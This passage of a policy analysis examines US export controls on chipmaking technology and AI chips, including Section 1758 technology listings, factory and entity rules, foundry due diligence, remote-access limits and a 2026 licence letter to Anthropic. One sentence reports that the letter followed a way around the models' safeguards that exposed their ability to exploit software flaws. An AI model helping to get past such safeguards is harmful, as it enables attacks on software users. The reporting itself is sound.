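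Pressure on allies could also make it harder to control the next important machine early. The EUV decision worked because the Dutch government used its own licensing power before China had any of the machines. At the time, no US law could force it to do so. The United States has jurisdiction over foreign tools largely because they contain American parts. If toolmakers replace those parts because of the threat of the MATCH Act, the United States will have less power over the next important machine and will again need the Dutch to cooperate voluntarily.

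## Listing technologies before their importance is established

To block exports of the next important machine as early as the Dutch blocked EUV, a government has to recognise its importance while China still has none. The United States has twice set up a permanent search for such technologies. The Defense Department began one in 1980, but export officials eventually stopped using its results. Congress ordered another in 2018, which has led to a few well-timed controls on chip technology. Stacked memory was on its list of candidates six years before the US restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

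### Controlling know-how instead of products

The first search grew out of the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force behind it. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and concluded that officials were focusing on the wrong exports. A country rarely learns how to make a product by buying one and taking it apart, but if the original manufacturer teaches its engineers the process, they can make the product and then improve on it.

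The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. The most effective were factories handed over in working order, licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. Trade exhibits came last, just below commercial literature. The task force wanted to drop most controls on products and concentrate on three things: detailed design and manufacturing know-how, products supplied with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how, and "keystone" equipment. A keystone machine is the one unusual machine in a production line that otherwise uses general-purpose tools. Khan made much the same case for restricting lithography 45 years later.

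The Bucy report separated small, steady improvements from "revolutionary" jumps, which it said are not predictable. It advised waiting for a jump and then protecting it tightly while few people understood how it worked. The refusal to let China buy an EUV machine in 2019 fits that advice well.

Congress wrote the three categories into an export law in 1979, along with a fourth for equipment that would reveal how an American weapon was made. The next year the Defense Department started the Militarily Critical Technologies List. Bucy's task force had complained that the existing control list was too long, but the new one soon had the same problem. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the Reagan administration wanted to expand it, and by the end of the decade critics said it covered almost every high technology. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987)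 suggested restricting controls to technologies that are easy to link to military uses.

The list grew partly because it is much harder to decide which chipmaking knowledge is critical than to check a chip's speed against a limit. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that each of the list's 20 sections depended on a group of volunteer experts, who interpreted "militarily critical" in their own ways. More than a third of the officials who were supposed to check the results said they lacked the expertise. A quarter didn't review them at all, and the programme counted their lack of response as agreement.

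The list also went out of date. The programme aimed to update every section at least every four years, but in 2006 nine of the 20 sections had not changed since 1996. The Air Force told its staff that year not to use the list. The department kept a second list, of technologies that might matter in the longer term, but many of the offices GAO interviewed had never heard of it.

In 2011 the Defense Department cut the budget for its Militarily Critical Technologies List and stopped updating it. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) found that officials reviewing exports asked experts they knew instead. By 2016, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department was using the government's existing control lists as its technical reference. This defeated the original purpose, because those lists can't show which technologies are missing from them.

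### What Section 1758 requires

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 orders a continuing search, across several agencies, for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already controlled. The agencies must invite public comment. In the text published by FindLaw, they also have to weigh three factors:

- how far other countries have developed the technology
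- how a control would affect its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad

The Commerce Department must then require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The State Department must propose the same control to the relevant international group. If the group hasn't adopted it within three years, officials may decide whether to keep the American control.

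The three factors do not include the probability that the technology will become important. The law covers technologies that "are essential" now, yet it also requires an advisory committee to identify ones that may develop over five or ten years. It gives no guidance on how to treat a technology with, for example, a 30 percent chance of becoming essential.

In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, which JD Supra lists in full. They were biotechnology, AI, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. BIS gave 46 examples under these headings, including "AI chipsets" and "Stacked Memory on Chip", a fair description of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The examples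 also included smart dust, molecular robotics and functional textiles.

So officials thought of stacked memory early enough to control it before Chinese companies bought any large quantity, but they would have had to know to pick it out of the 46. In its comment on the notice, ITIF suggested that BIS narrow the choice by considering how much military advantage a technology would give, whether the export was a product, a process or intellectual property, and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere.

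By May 2022 BIS had added 38 entries to the control list under Section 1758, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*. Of these, 24 were chemicals used to make chemical weapons. The two entries on advanced chipmaking covered software for designing EUV masks and technology for producing chips below a certain feature size, and no entry covered memory.

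BIS had even less success with foundational technologies. It published a short notice about them in August 2020 but had still not identified one when it stopped distinguishing them from emerging technologies in May 2022. It said that sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls, as with four marine toxins. The toxins seem foundational because they already exist in nature, but they also seem emerging because turning them into weapons would take new methods of synthesis. HBM would have been just as awkward to classify, because it was already on sale but still changing with every generation.

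### Whether the category is nearly empty

Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS from 2010 to 2017, doubted in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* that the search would find much, and he compared the category to an empty set. Until an emerging technology has specific uses, officials can't describe it precisely enough for exporters to know what is illegal, and American courts strike down vague laws. A foundational technology is easy to describe, but it is usually already available from many countries. He also warned that tight American controls had helped to create foreign competitors in machine tools, commercial space and thermal imaging.

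Critics blamed the delay on slow administration. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer wrote to the commerce secretary to demand an explanation. In June 2021 a congressional commission on China accused the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of failing to meet its legal responsibilities. Representative Michael McCaul objected to the 2022 change because he feared foundational technologies would escape control.

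Hirschhorn predicted that the search would produce roughly what the existing system would have produced anyway, and he was mostly right about the early entries, which were mainly weapons chemicals. But HBM is a good counterexample to his main argument, because in 2018 it was neither vague nor widespread. A handful of companies made it, and its datasheets gave the bandwidth and dimensions that BIS later used to define its control. Early controls are probably most promising for technologies at this stage, when a few suppliers already sell them but AI doesn't yet depend on them.

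The law required BIS to look for such technologies but gave it little new power over them, since BIS could already have restricted HBM under its ordinary authority.

### How the chip entries turned out

BIS made its most important additions for chips in August 2022 and September 2024. The table gives a rough score for each.

| Technology | Added | Has it mattered to advanced chips? | Did the control come before China had its own? |
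|---|---|---|---|
| Design software for gate-all-around transistors | August 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Gallium oxide and diamond wafers | August 2022 | Not so far | Unclear |
| Know-how for making gate-all-around transistors | September 2024 | Yes | Yes, though TSMC and Samsung already had it |
| Microscopes and software for copying chips | September 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chips that work in extreme cold | September 2024 | No | Too early to tell |

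In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel, so less current leaks as the transistor gets smaller. Chipmakers need this design for their newest processes. In December 2021, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the software used to design chips with these transistors, about six months before Samsung began the first commercial production of such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) put the American control, the clearest success of the four, into effect in October 2022.

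Even so, BIS admitted that it would be hard to determine which software the rule covered. The rule applies to software "specially designed" for gate-all-around chips, but the same programs often handle several kinds of transistor, so BIS asked the industry which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around designs.

Chinese companies still lack a good substitute for foreign chip design software. DIGITIMES reported in January 2023 that eight of Samsung's 23 design software partners were Chinese, but a partner may cover only a few stages of the work. In 2026, no Chinese company offered a complete set of digital design tools that could compete at advanced processes, according to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture*). China's share of the world market for design software rose from 0.9 percent in 2018 to 5.3 percent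 in 2024, according to DigitalToday.

The effect on China has probably been small. Chinese fabs can't yet make gate-all-around chips in volume, so the software would mainly help companies that design chips for foreign fabs. Ordinary design software matters much more to China. In May 2025, BIS sent letters telling the three leading suppliers that they needed licences to sell it to China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). The administration lifted the requirement about six weeks later as part of a trade deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025).

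Huawei may also be able to avoid gate-all-around transistors. In May 2026 it presented LogicFolding, a method of folding a flat circuit into vertical layers. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 without EUV. Researchers at Peking University built a prototype design tool for it, because the existing American tools for 3D chips join separate dies and don't fold the circuits inside one. If the method works, a control that names one kind of transistor would do little to stop it. (That is a big "if". Cao reported that analysts expected Chinese software companies to have a hard time catching up with their American rivals.)

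A much older entry on the US list, for "neural network integrated circuits", had the same weakness. Officials had correctly guessed that neural networks would need chips, but the wording didn't fit the chips that people ended up using. BIS had to write a new entry for Nvidia's processors in 2022, and it deleted the old one in 2024 because the new one had replaced it.

Gallium oxide and diamond can work at higher voltages and temperatures than the materials now used in radar and power electronics. BIS controlled them for their military potential, so judging them by their importance to AI is a little unfair. They would still have failed the test in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which would allow controls on an advanced material only after it had demonstrably improved a weapon. China was also unlikely to run short of raw materials, since it refines nearly all the world's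 gallium and makes most of the world's synthetic diamond. The control probably costs little because the market is small, but so far it has had no visible benefit for AI policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created 18 entries, many of them for quantum computing. The quantum entries include chips for extreme cold, which would control a quantum processor from inside its refrigerator. The rule also extended licence requirements for some etching tools and EUV masks, but these were already important to chipmaking, so their inclusion is weak evidence of regulators' foresight.

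The entry on manufacturing gate-all-around transistors comes closest to what Bucy wanted. It covers the "process recipes" that a fab uses at each step and leaves out finished chips, layout files and design software. Because TSMC and Samsung had developed their own recipes, the control depends on Taiwan and South Korea restricting those too.

The control list entries that have mattered covered a technology that the leading chipmakers had already chosen. These entries are a small sample, and they exclude technologies that BIS didn't list. In September 2024, BIS added cryogenic chips and quantum materials but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling at the time.

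### Judging today's candidates

Officials can apply the decision model's three tests (need, scarcity and the rival's own ability) to technologies that look promising now. Four candidates do well on one or two of the tests, but none clearly does well on all three.

**Optical links.** Electrical signals fade quickly in copper at high speeds, so data centres use transceivers, small modules that turn the signals into light and back. Newer designs move the optical parts closer to the processor, either into its package ("co-packaged" optics) or next to it on the board ("near-packaged" optics). *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported in September that the two designs were still competing.

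In August, Liu (2026) reported in *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers* that the US communications regulator was considering restrictions on new Chinese transceiver models, though these models escaped the curbs the following month. China is already a major supplier of transceivers, so restricting American exports of the same modules would achieve very little. The scarce item, if there is one, would be a part inside the newer designs, such as a laser or an optical chip that Chinese companies have to import. Officials can't identify that part with any confidence until the industry settles on a design.

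**Advanced packaging.** Wang thought in 2024 that China was behind in packaging more because of low investment than because of export controls, and that two Chinese companies, JCET and Tongfu, had methods similar to TSMC's. That suggests China could catch up fairly quickly if it spent more. But stacking is now one of China's main ways to work around its lack of EUV, which makes stacking tools more valuable. The final defence bill would already restrict two kinds of bonding tool. Huawei planned to use LogicFolding first in 2026 phone processors, which foreign analysts can examine by buying a phone and taking it apart.

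**AI chips that avoid HBM.** There are at least two ways to do this. Nvidia announced a processor in September 2025 that reads long prompts using the cheaper memory found in gaming cards. The American company Groq keeps the whole model in SRAM inside the processor, and Nvidia agreed to license its technology that December. The trouble with SRAM is that it takes up a lot of space. Groq's first chip holds 0.23 gigabytes, so a model of 70 gigabytes needs:

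Chips = 70 ÷ 0.23 = about 304

A single H200 could hold the same model. But Groq's chip used a 14 nm process, which SMIC can match. If Chinese companies could make such systems affordable, they would need neither HBM nor EUV, and the United States would have little left to withhold. This candidate therefore mainly shows that the existing HBM control could lose its value.

**Ordinary processors for AI agents.** Besides generating text, an AI agent runs programs, searches files and opens web pages, mostly on CPUs. Intel said in January 2026 that it couldn't make enough server CPUs to meet demand, which it attributed partly to AI.

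Suppose an agent spends 60 seconds of a task on an AI chip and 40 seconds on a CPU. With a CPU half as fast, the CPU part takes 80 seconds and the whole task takes 140 seconds instead of 100. But the AI chip can serve other agents in the meantime, so a data centre can get the same total output by installing twice as many CPUs. Slower CPUs would raise costs and make users wait longer, but they wouldn't stop the work. Chinese companies, including Huawei, also make their own server CPUs.

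The table suggests what would justify a control on each candidate, and what a mistaken one would cost.

| Candidate | Sign that would justify a control | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optical links | One design wins, and Chinese AI systems depend on an imported part for it | High: China could withhold the transceivers that American data centres buy |
| Advanced packaging | Chinese companies have spare processor dies and HBM but can't assemble enough of them | Moderate: toolmakers lose sales, and Chinese rivals get their customers |
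| AI chips that avoid HBM | Chinese companies run large models on them at a competitive price, using a foreign part they can't replace | High for gaming memory, which is in millions of consumer products |
| CPUs for agents | Chinese AI chips sit idle for lack of CPUs, and domestic makers can't fill the gap | Very high: banks and offices use the same chips, and China provided over a quarter of Intel's revenue in 2024 |

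On this evidence, packaging is the strongest candidate and CPUs are the weakest. That ranking could change within a year. It also depends on the aim, since a government that wants the largest possible lead might act on packaging before the sign appears.

### Steps short of a full control

Officials who aren't ready to ban a candidate technology can begin by requiring reports. In September 2024 BIS wanted to protect quantum know-how, but more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States go to temporary residents. BIS concluded that requiring a licence for every Chinese employee would be devastating to the field. It let the work continue as long as employers reported each year who had access, but kept the power to require a licence for any of those employees.

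The same approach would suit optical parts. Makers of advanced lasers and optical chips could report their Chinese sales each quarter, and a sudden rise would be an early sign of either real dependence or stockpiling. There is a precedent in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), under which the licence exemption for American-owned buyers in five countries depends on reporting. Reports wouldn't help much with a technology that China makes for itself, so officials would have to track chips without HBM by watching Chinese products and prices.

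A temporary classification is a stronger step because it requires a licence, but it expires unless officials renew it. BIS used one for software that analyses satellite images automatically, and extended it for another year in January 2022. Entries on the Militarily Critical Technologies List, by contrast, stayed until somebody removed them. The three-year clause in Section 1758 is a weaker limit than automatic expiry, since it allows officials to reconsider a control but doesn't end it.

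Narrow entries on know-how are useful when a product has many ordinary uses. The gate-all-around entry is a good model. BIS excluded similar transistors in flash memory, because it had never meant to cover them, and allowed existing projects with companies in allied countries to continue. A similar entry for packaging might cover the recipe for bonding layers of logic but not the bonding used in camera sensors. Such an entry should take effect before engineers teach the recipe to anyone in China.

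Expert panels can help choose among the candidates if they are required to rank them. Under Section 1758, the advisory committee should meet at least every 120 days and half of its members should be cleared to see classified information, but there is no limit on how many technologies it can name. A panel limited to ten technologies would have to drop one whenever it added another.

The members could also attach a probability and a date to each choice, such as a 30 percent chance that packaging will limit Chinese production of AI chips by 2029. After several years, BIS could check whether the events they rated at 30 percent happened about 30 percent of the time. Neither search seems to have kept such a record, so after more than 40 years there is still no good measure of how well officials can predict which technologies will matter.

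## Using rules that do not name a technology

Officials who can't tell which component will matter next can instead restrict everything that goes to a particular factory, company or use. Such a rule covers even machines that haven't been invented yet. Officials still have to choose which factories, companies or uses to restrict, and for chips they usually do that with a technical measure. This means they have to predict which of a Chinese chip factory's products will matter in 2030, but not what the factory will want to buy.

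The table compares the main rules of this kind.

| Rule | What triggers it | How fast BIS can use it | What the exporter must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use control | The buyer's purpose | Slow to write, but then covers new items at once | What the buyer will do with the item |
| Entity List | A party's name on the list | After a vote by several agencies | Who is taking part in the sale |
| Ownership rule | A listed company's stake in the buyer | Automatically, once the rule is in force | Who owns the buyer |
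| Limit on help by US persons | An American's work for a restricted activity | Five days after release, in 2022 | What the work will support |
| Legal presumption | A broad class of product | Fifteen days after publication, in 2025 | Enough to show that the product is not a restricted one |
| Is-informed letter | A notice from BIS | The same day | What the notice covers |

### The October 2022 control on chip factories

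Since October 2022, a seller has needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if it knows that the item will help to develop or make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted a factory as advanced if it made logic chips at 16/14 nm or below (or with non-planar transistors), flash memory with at least 128 layers, or DRAM at 18 nm or below. The Bureau presumes that it will refuse a licence unless the factory belongs to a company from the United States or an allied country. A law firm's client note, Faegre Drinker's *BIS Announces New Export Controls on Advance Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), pointed out that the control covers even "EAR99" goods, the catch-all class for products that the control list does not describe.

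An American company selling an ordinary water pump to a Chinese factory needs a licence if it knows the factory makes 14 nm chips, but not if it has no idea what the factory makes. The rule is stricter for chipmaking tools, materials, software and know-how on the control list. A company selling those to a Chinese chip factory also needs a licence if it doesn't know whether the factory is advanced.

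"Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate failure to ask. BIS therefore advises sellers to get a written statement from the customer about the end use and to check it against whatever else they can find out. If the customer is a distributor with no final customer yet, BIS suggests getting its written promise to name the final customer later or to apply for any licence the resale requires.

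This control took effect on the day BIS released it. If a company invents a new kind of etching machine in 2028, the licence requirement will apply from the first sale to an advanced Chinese factory, without a new list entry. Adding the machine to the list under Section 1758 would take longer because BIS would first have to ask for public comments. BIS avoided Section 1758 for the new tool controls in the same 2022 rule for that reason.

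The rule also covered any item that a seller knew would be used to make listed chipmaking equipment in China. It therefore already applied to many of the parts that the MATCH Act would name, such as power generators, if they were under US jurisdiction. A named part is still easier to control, because the seller needs a licence even if it sells through distributors and has never heard of the toolmaker that ends up with the part.

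US jurisdiction over goods doesn't cover a foreign machine with no American content or technology. BIS closed some of this gap by restricting what Americans can do. Since 12 October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to ship or service even wholly foreign equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory, or to help someone else supply it. The law lets BIS restrict such work only if it relates to certain dangers, such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and that an American engineer can't easily tell which Chinese chips will, because China mixes civilian and military industry.

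Like the limits on AI chips, the definition of an advanced factory has needed correcting. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the 18 nm test for DRAM in December 2024, it took the new limits from an industry roadmap that turned out not to match the memory that factories were making. Six weeks later, BIS raised the limit on memory cell size from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the limit on density from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. Both changes brought more factories under the control.

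### Naming the buyer

The Entity List names the buyers it restricts, so it doesn't need to define an advanced factory. Officials can list an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. In 2015, BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build supercomputers that officials believed were helping with nuclear weapons work. For many listed Chinese companies, the licence requirement covers every item under US jurisdiction, so officials don't have to predict what those companies will want next.

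A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

A listed company can buy through a subsidiary that isn't listed. In September 2025 BIS tried to stop this with a rule that covered any company at least half owned by listed ones. Exporters had to check who owned each customer, and new subsidiaries were restricted as soon as they existed. The rule lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked this to the truce between the United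 States and China. The ownership rule would have been the easiest of these measures to keep current because it contains no technical limit, but it still depends on trade negotiations.

### Presuming that a chip is controlled

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies, and it may have to rely on the customer's description of what a chip can do. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that its 2023 warning about designs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors was too weak. Some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the limits for AI processors, and a customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company package several together. Contracts could also forbid a foundry from examining its customer's design files.

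BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which shifts the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, officials presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The company can overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- The designer is on a list of companies that the government has approved, or has temporary "authorised" status. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla.
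- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation gives no limit for 2028.) This allows for growth in ordinary processors. Apple's M4, a tablet and laptop chip from 2024, already has 28 billion.

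The count is an estimate that a foundry can make without seeing the design:

Approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre that the process allows × die area

At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 280 square millimetres counts as 28 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but a package with two of these dies counts as 56 billion. The foundry therefore has to know how the dies will be packaged, so the rule relies on companies that do the packaging themselves or that BIS has vetted.

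A package below the limit could still be an advanced AI chip, though BIS thought this very unlikely. A chip with the A100's design and 35 percent of its area would have a TPP of about 1,750 and the same performance density as the A100, which would put it in the upper tier of the 2023 limits. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, it would be counted as having about 29 billion transistors, which is below the limit. Selling it to China without a licence would still be illegal, but the presumption would not alert the foundry.

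The rule also gives BIS information about chip designers. Until April 2026, a designer from Taiwan or an allied country could become authorised by giving the foundry details about itself and its chips, which the foundry reported to BIS every quarter. Since then, a new designer has also had to apply for approval, and its temporary status ends after 180 days. Foundries must ask, for example, whether a freight company is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

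### Remote access to chips abroad

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting AI chips in another country. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule of 19 November 2026 keeps part of that position but limits how much computing power a data centre can provide.

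Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together if they share resources and balance their work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

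Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758

That is less than 1 percent of the 100,000 processors in a leading data centre. A data centre in Japan that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company would be below the limit. If it rented out another 60, it would need a licence, even though the chips are already in the building, because the rule also covers a change of use. Data centres that were already over the limit on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case.

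The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

The same rule added the licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and the commerce secretary can extend the requirement to other countries. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

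### What the remote access rule assumes

The rule doesn't name a chip, but it assumes that TPP is a good measure of what a data centre can do for a Chinese customer. The table shows how many chips it would take to pass the limit and how fast that many chips could read their memory.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the limit | Combined memory bandwidth (million GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 3.7 |
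| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.7 |

The H100 and H200 have the same processor, so the rule treats them as equal. But the H200s could read memory 43 percent faster, which matters a lot for running reasoning models. A data centre full of H20s might not need a licence under this rule at all, because the H20 falls outside the entry for AI chips on which the rule depends. The remote access rule has therefore inherited the blind spot about memory from the 2023 limits. (The AI OVERWATCH Act's clause on "substantially similar" products is one way to cover such chips.)

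TPP also measures speed, but the size of a training run depends on speed multiplied by time. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. A customer with 757 H100s, one fewer than the limit, could supply that many in about five months. A much larger run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same customer more than ten years, assuming the chips reached 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. The limit should therefore keep Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad, but not from training useful ones.

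Running finished models is harder to limit in this way. A Chinese company could apparently rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run a separate copy of its model at each. The sites wouldn't count as linked, and the company wouldn't need to link them because the copies don't have to exchange data.

The exemption for recommender systems involves another guess, that they will remain distinguishable from language models. The same chips can run a recommender and train a language model, and some newer recommenders use the same type of neural network as language models. An operator would have to watch its customer's work closely to tell the difference. If the two kinds of system continue to become more alike, customers could easily disguise restricted work as exempt work.

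### Letters to single companies

BIS can act fastest by telling a company directly that a particular export needs a licence. Under the 2022 chip rule, a senior official can do this orally if a written notice follows within two working days. The notice itself creates the requirement, so the company doesn't have to work out what its customer is doing. BIS used such notices for Nvidia's H20 and for chip design software in 2025. In January 2025 it also said it could send them about goods made abroad, if those goods met the conditions of an existing foreign direct product rule. That could help it reach foreign suppliers such as Samsung quickly.

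The broadest use of a letter so far concerned AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order was reportedly triggered by a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

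A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the restrictions on the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards. By using a letter, the government had been able to act very quickly, without predicting which technology would matter. But it had published no criteria for doing so, and the first letter cut off American and allied businesses in the middle of their work. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of Washington denying access to GPS led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo.

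### Uncertainty, uneven enforcement and overreach

A rule based on a customer's intentions is harder for a company to apply than one based on a chip's TPP, which the company can calculate from the chip's specifications. BIS expected the 2022 control on chip factories and toolmaking to produce only 25 licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for AI chips and the computers that contain them. The number of applications is a poor measure of the burden, because every seller has to investigate its customers, and a seller that expects a refusal will usually drop the sale instead of applying.

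Operators of foreign data centres also face uncertainty about past remote access deals. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's comments on those deals in the November rule "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now have to defend contracts it thought were legal.

Enforcement is uneven because the rules depend on what each seller knows. A company that questions its customers carefully may discover a restricted use and lose the sale to a competitor that asked fewer questions. Officials can punish deliberate ignorance, but they must first find and prove it. BIS has seen Chinese buyers use shell companies and false specifications. A large foundry with a legal department is more likely to notice these tactics than a small distributor or a new data centre abroad.

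The clearest complaint of overreach concerned the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with easier access for 18 close allies and caps on computing power for most other countries. It would also have controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS had promised that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), replied that the rule covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. SIA's members stood to lose sales, but the governments that faced caps also objected.

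When BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The five-country requirement and the remote access limit address the same risk, that chips sold elsewhere will serve China, but affect far fewer countries and customers.

### Narrowing a broad rule later

Supporters of broad rules can reply that officials don't have to get the scope right at first, because they can exempt harmless trade once they know more about it. BIS has often done this. In October 2022 it issued a licence, valid until April 2023, that let foreign companies keep assembling and testing AI chips in China for customers elsewhere. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a way to approve trusted data centres in advance, so that exporters wouldn't need a licence for each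 delivery.

This changes the calculation of when to act early. In the model from earlier, with V = 10, W = 6 and F = 2, acting early was worthwhile if the chance that an item would prove critical was above one third. If exemptions remove three-quarters of the cost of a needless control, F falls to 0.5 and the threshold becomes:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 − 6) = about 11 percent

However, large companies tend to get exemptions first. Nvidia and Apple were on the approved list of designers from the start, while a start-up had to apply. Exemptions can also loosen a control that officials still need, and each one gives buyers another way to try to get around it. Some of the harm remains even after an exemption is granted. Anthropic's foreign customers got their access back within weeks, but they had learned that they could lose it without warning.

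A broad rule with later exemptions makes the most sense for goods that buyers can stockpile, such as HBM. Nobody can stockpile access to a running model, so unless the danger is immediate, officials lose little by taking a few days to write criteria and exempt allies before they send the letter.

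## Checking whether a control works and when to change it

Before officials narrow or widen a control, they need to know what effect it has had. They can only estimate this, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the control. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives a Cold War example. In 1978 the official who ran the Defense Department's export control work estimated that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Soviet economy was also bad at turning foreign technology into products, and the study suggests that this mattered more than the controls.

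### What to measure, and against what

Officials can follow at least five indicators, and each has a typical way of misleading them.

| Indicator | What it helps to show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip output and quality | How far China can supply itself | Chinese chips may contain foreign dies and memory |
| China's total computing power | What its AI companies have to work with | Official figures miss smuggled and rented chips |
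| Prices and shortages | Whether buyers want more chips than they can get | A worldwide shortage also raises prices |
| Performance of Chinese AI models | What China can do with its chips | Models depend on much besides chips |
| Suppliers' revenue and research spending | What the control costs exporters | A boom can hide the losses |

Each indicator also needs a comparison. China's computing power is best compared with what it would have had if it had kept buying American chips. Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

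China was already trying to replace its foreign suppliers before the controls, so only the extra speed counts as their effect on its independence. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) reports a thought experiment from the think tank CSIS in which the United States sells China nuclear submarines, and China copies them as fast as it can and passes the technology to its own shipyards.

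### Why model performance is a poor test

The performance of Chinese models seems the most natural test of the chip controls, since the controls are aimed at AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The United States was tightening its controls during that time, so by this test they appear to have failed.

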